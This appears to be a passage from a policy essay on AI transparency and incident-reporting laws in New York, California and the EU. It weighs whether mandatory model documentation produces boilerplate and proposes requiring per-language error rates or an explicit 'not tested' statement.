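In New York, frontier developers must also report serious safety incidents to the state within 72 hours. These reports would be good evidence of how models fail in use, but Bot Mutiny notes that they are exempt from the state's public records law. Someone choosing a model won't be able to request them.

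On 17 November, New York's attorney general announced a unit to enforce the state's RAISE Act, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). Illinois has passed a similar law that takes effect in 2027. As of 4 November 2026, no federal AI statute had overridden the state laws, according to 張's Taiwanese news report *紐約AI監管開第一槍！新安全法上路，OpenAI、Anthropic面臨嚴格審查* (2026).

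### Whether documents changed after the duties began

It is hard to tell from published documents whether these laws have made a difference. In the EU, developers could have greatly improved the documentation they give to customers and authorities without changing what they publish. The survey by Chae and colleagues can't show a change either, because it covers a single day, ten days after California's law took effect, and most of the models in it fall outside that law. The Foundation Model Transparency Index has several years of scores, but most of its indicators changed in the 2025 edition, so the new scores are hard to compare with earlier ones.

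Some published documents improved at about the time California's law could have affected them. Campsie and colleagues describe Grok 4.6 as the first Grok model with an extensive card, and it came out after Grok 4.1, whose card dates from November 2025. The law may have contributed, since a minimum requirement should most affect the developers that published least. But xAI had also just received one of the lowest scores in the Transparency Index, and customers may have been asking for more documentation.

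Neither state requires developers to report uncertainty. In spring 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic gave no confidence intervals for their virology tests, but their 2026 system cards include intervals for several other tests. If developers add an item that no law requires, perhaps because of criticism from researchers or pressure from competitors, they may have added the required items for the same reasons.

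A better study would score the same items in documents from before and after January 2026, for developers above California's legal threshold and for others just below it. If only the documents from developers above the threshold improved, the law would be the likely cause. The main difficulty is that very few developers are above the threshold, so one company's change of policy could decide the result.

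### The objection that mandates produce boilerplate

Critics of disclosure laws argue that companies will comply by publishing text that tells readers nothing. Chae and colleagues cite a 2011 article by the legal scholars Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider, who found that mandatory notices often fail to inform people. Such notices also cost money and can crowd out more useful information. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), Raposo argues that the EU's AI Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the 2026 changes mostly postponed the problem.

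The objection has some support in model documentation. In the sample of 378 Hugging Face cards from 2022, 31% had an "intended use" heading with nothing under it. Anthropic's prospectus has 93 pages of risk factors but no failure rate that a hospital could use. Drafting tools will probably make the problem worse, because a developer can now use them to produce a page of plausible warnings in seconds.

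Chae and colleagues reply that mandatory notices fail mostly with ordinary consumers, while the readers of model cards have more technical skill. They add that weak voluntary documentation may lead governments to impose stricter rules. The first point is convincing when the reader is a software firm that builds on a model, but less so when it is a clinic or an asylum office. Chae and colleagues also accept part of the objection and warn against putting too many items in a template.

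A stronger reply is that the amount of boilerplate depends on how the duty is worded. If a law requires developers to "describe limitations across languages", they can comply by writing that performance may vary. The law could instead require, for each supported language, either an error rate and the number of test messages or a statement that the developer had not tested it. The shortest entry might be "Yoruba: 12% errors in 300 messages. Pashto: not tested." From that, a company can work out a margin of error of about 4 percentage points for Yoruba and knows that it must run its own test for Pashto. California already requires a list of supported languages, so this rule would add two columns to it.

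Developers could still choose easy test questions. Chae and colleagues use the term "safetywashing" for reporting measures that look good without making a model safer. The STREAM standard includes a sample question and a comparison with human performance, which would help readers recognize an easy test. Someone with the relevant expertise would still have to check, and a regulator would find it much harder to prove that a test was too easy than that a report is missing.

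A law that accepted "not tested" as an answer wouldn't force anyone to run a test, but it would make it harder for developers to hide bad results by staying silent. In the earlier example of three models, the developer whose model failed 20% of the time could stay silent and pass for one that had never run a test. Under the invented rule, that developer would have to publish the figure or lie about having it, so the rule would need a penalty for false statements. California's law has one, but it covers statements about catastrophic risk and a large developer's compliance with its own safety framework, not a claim that nobody tested the model in Pashto.
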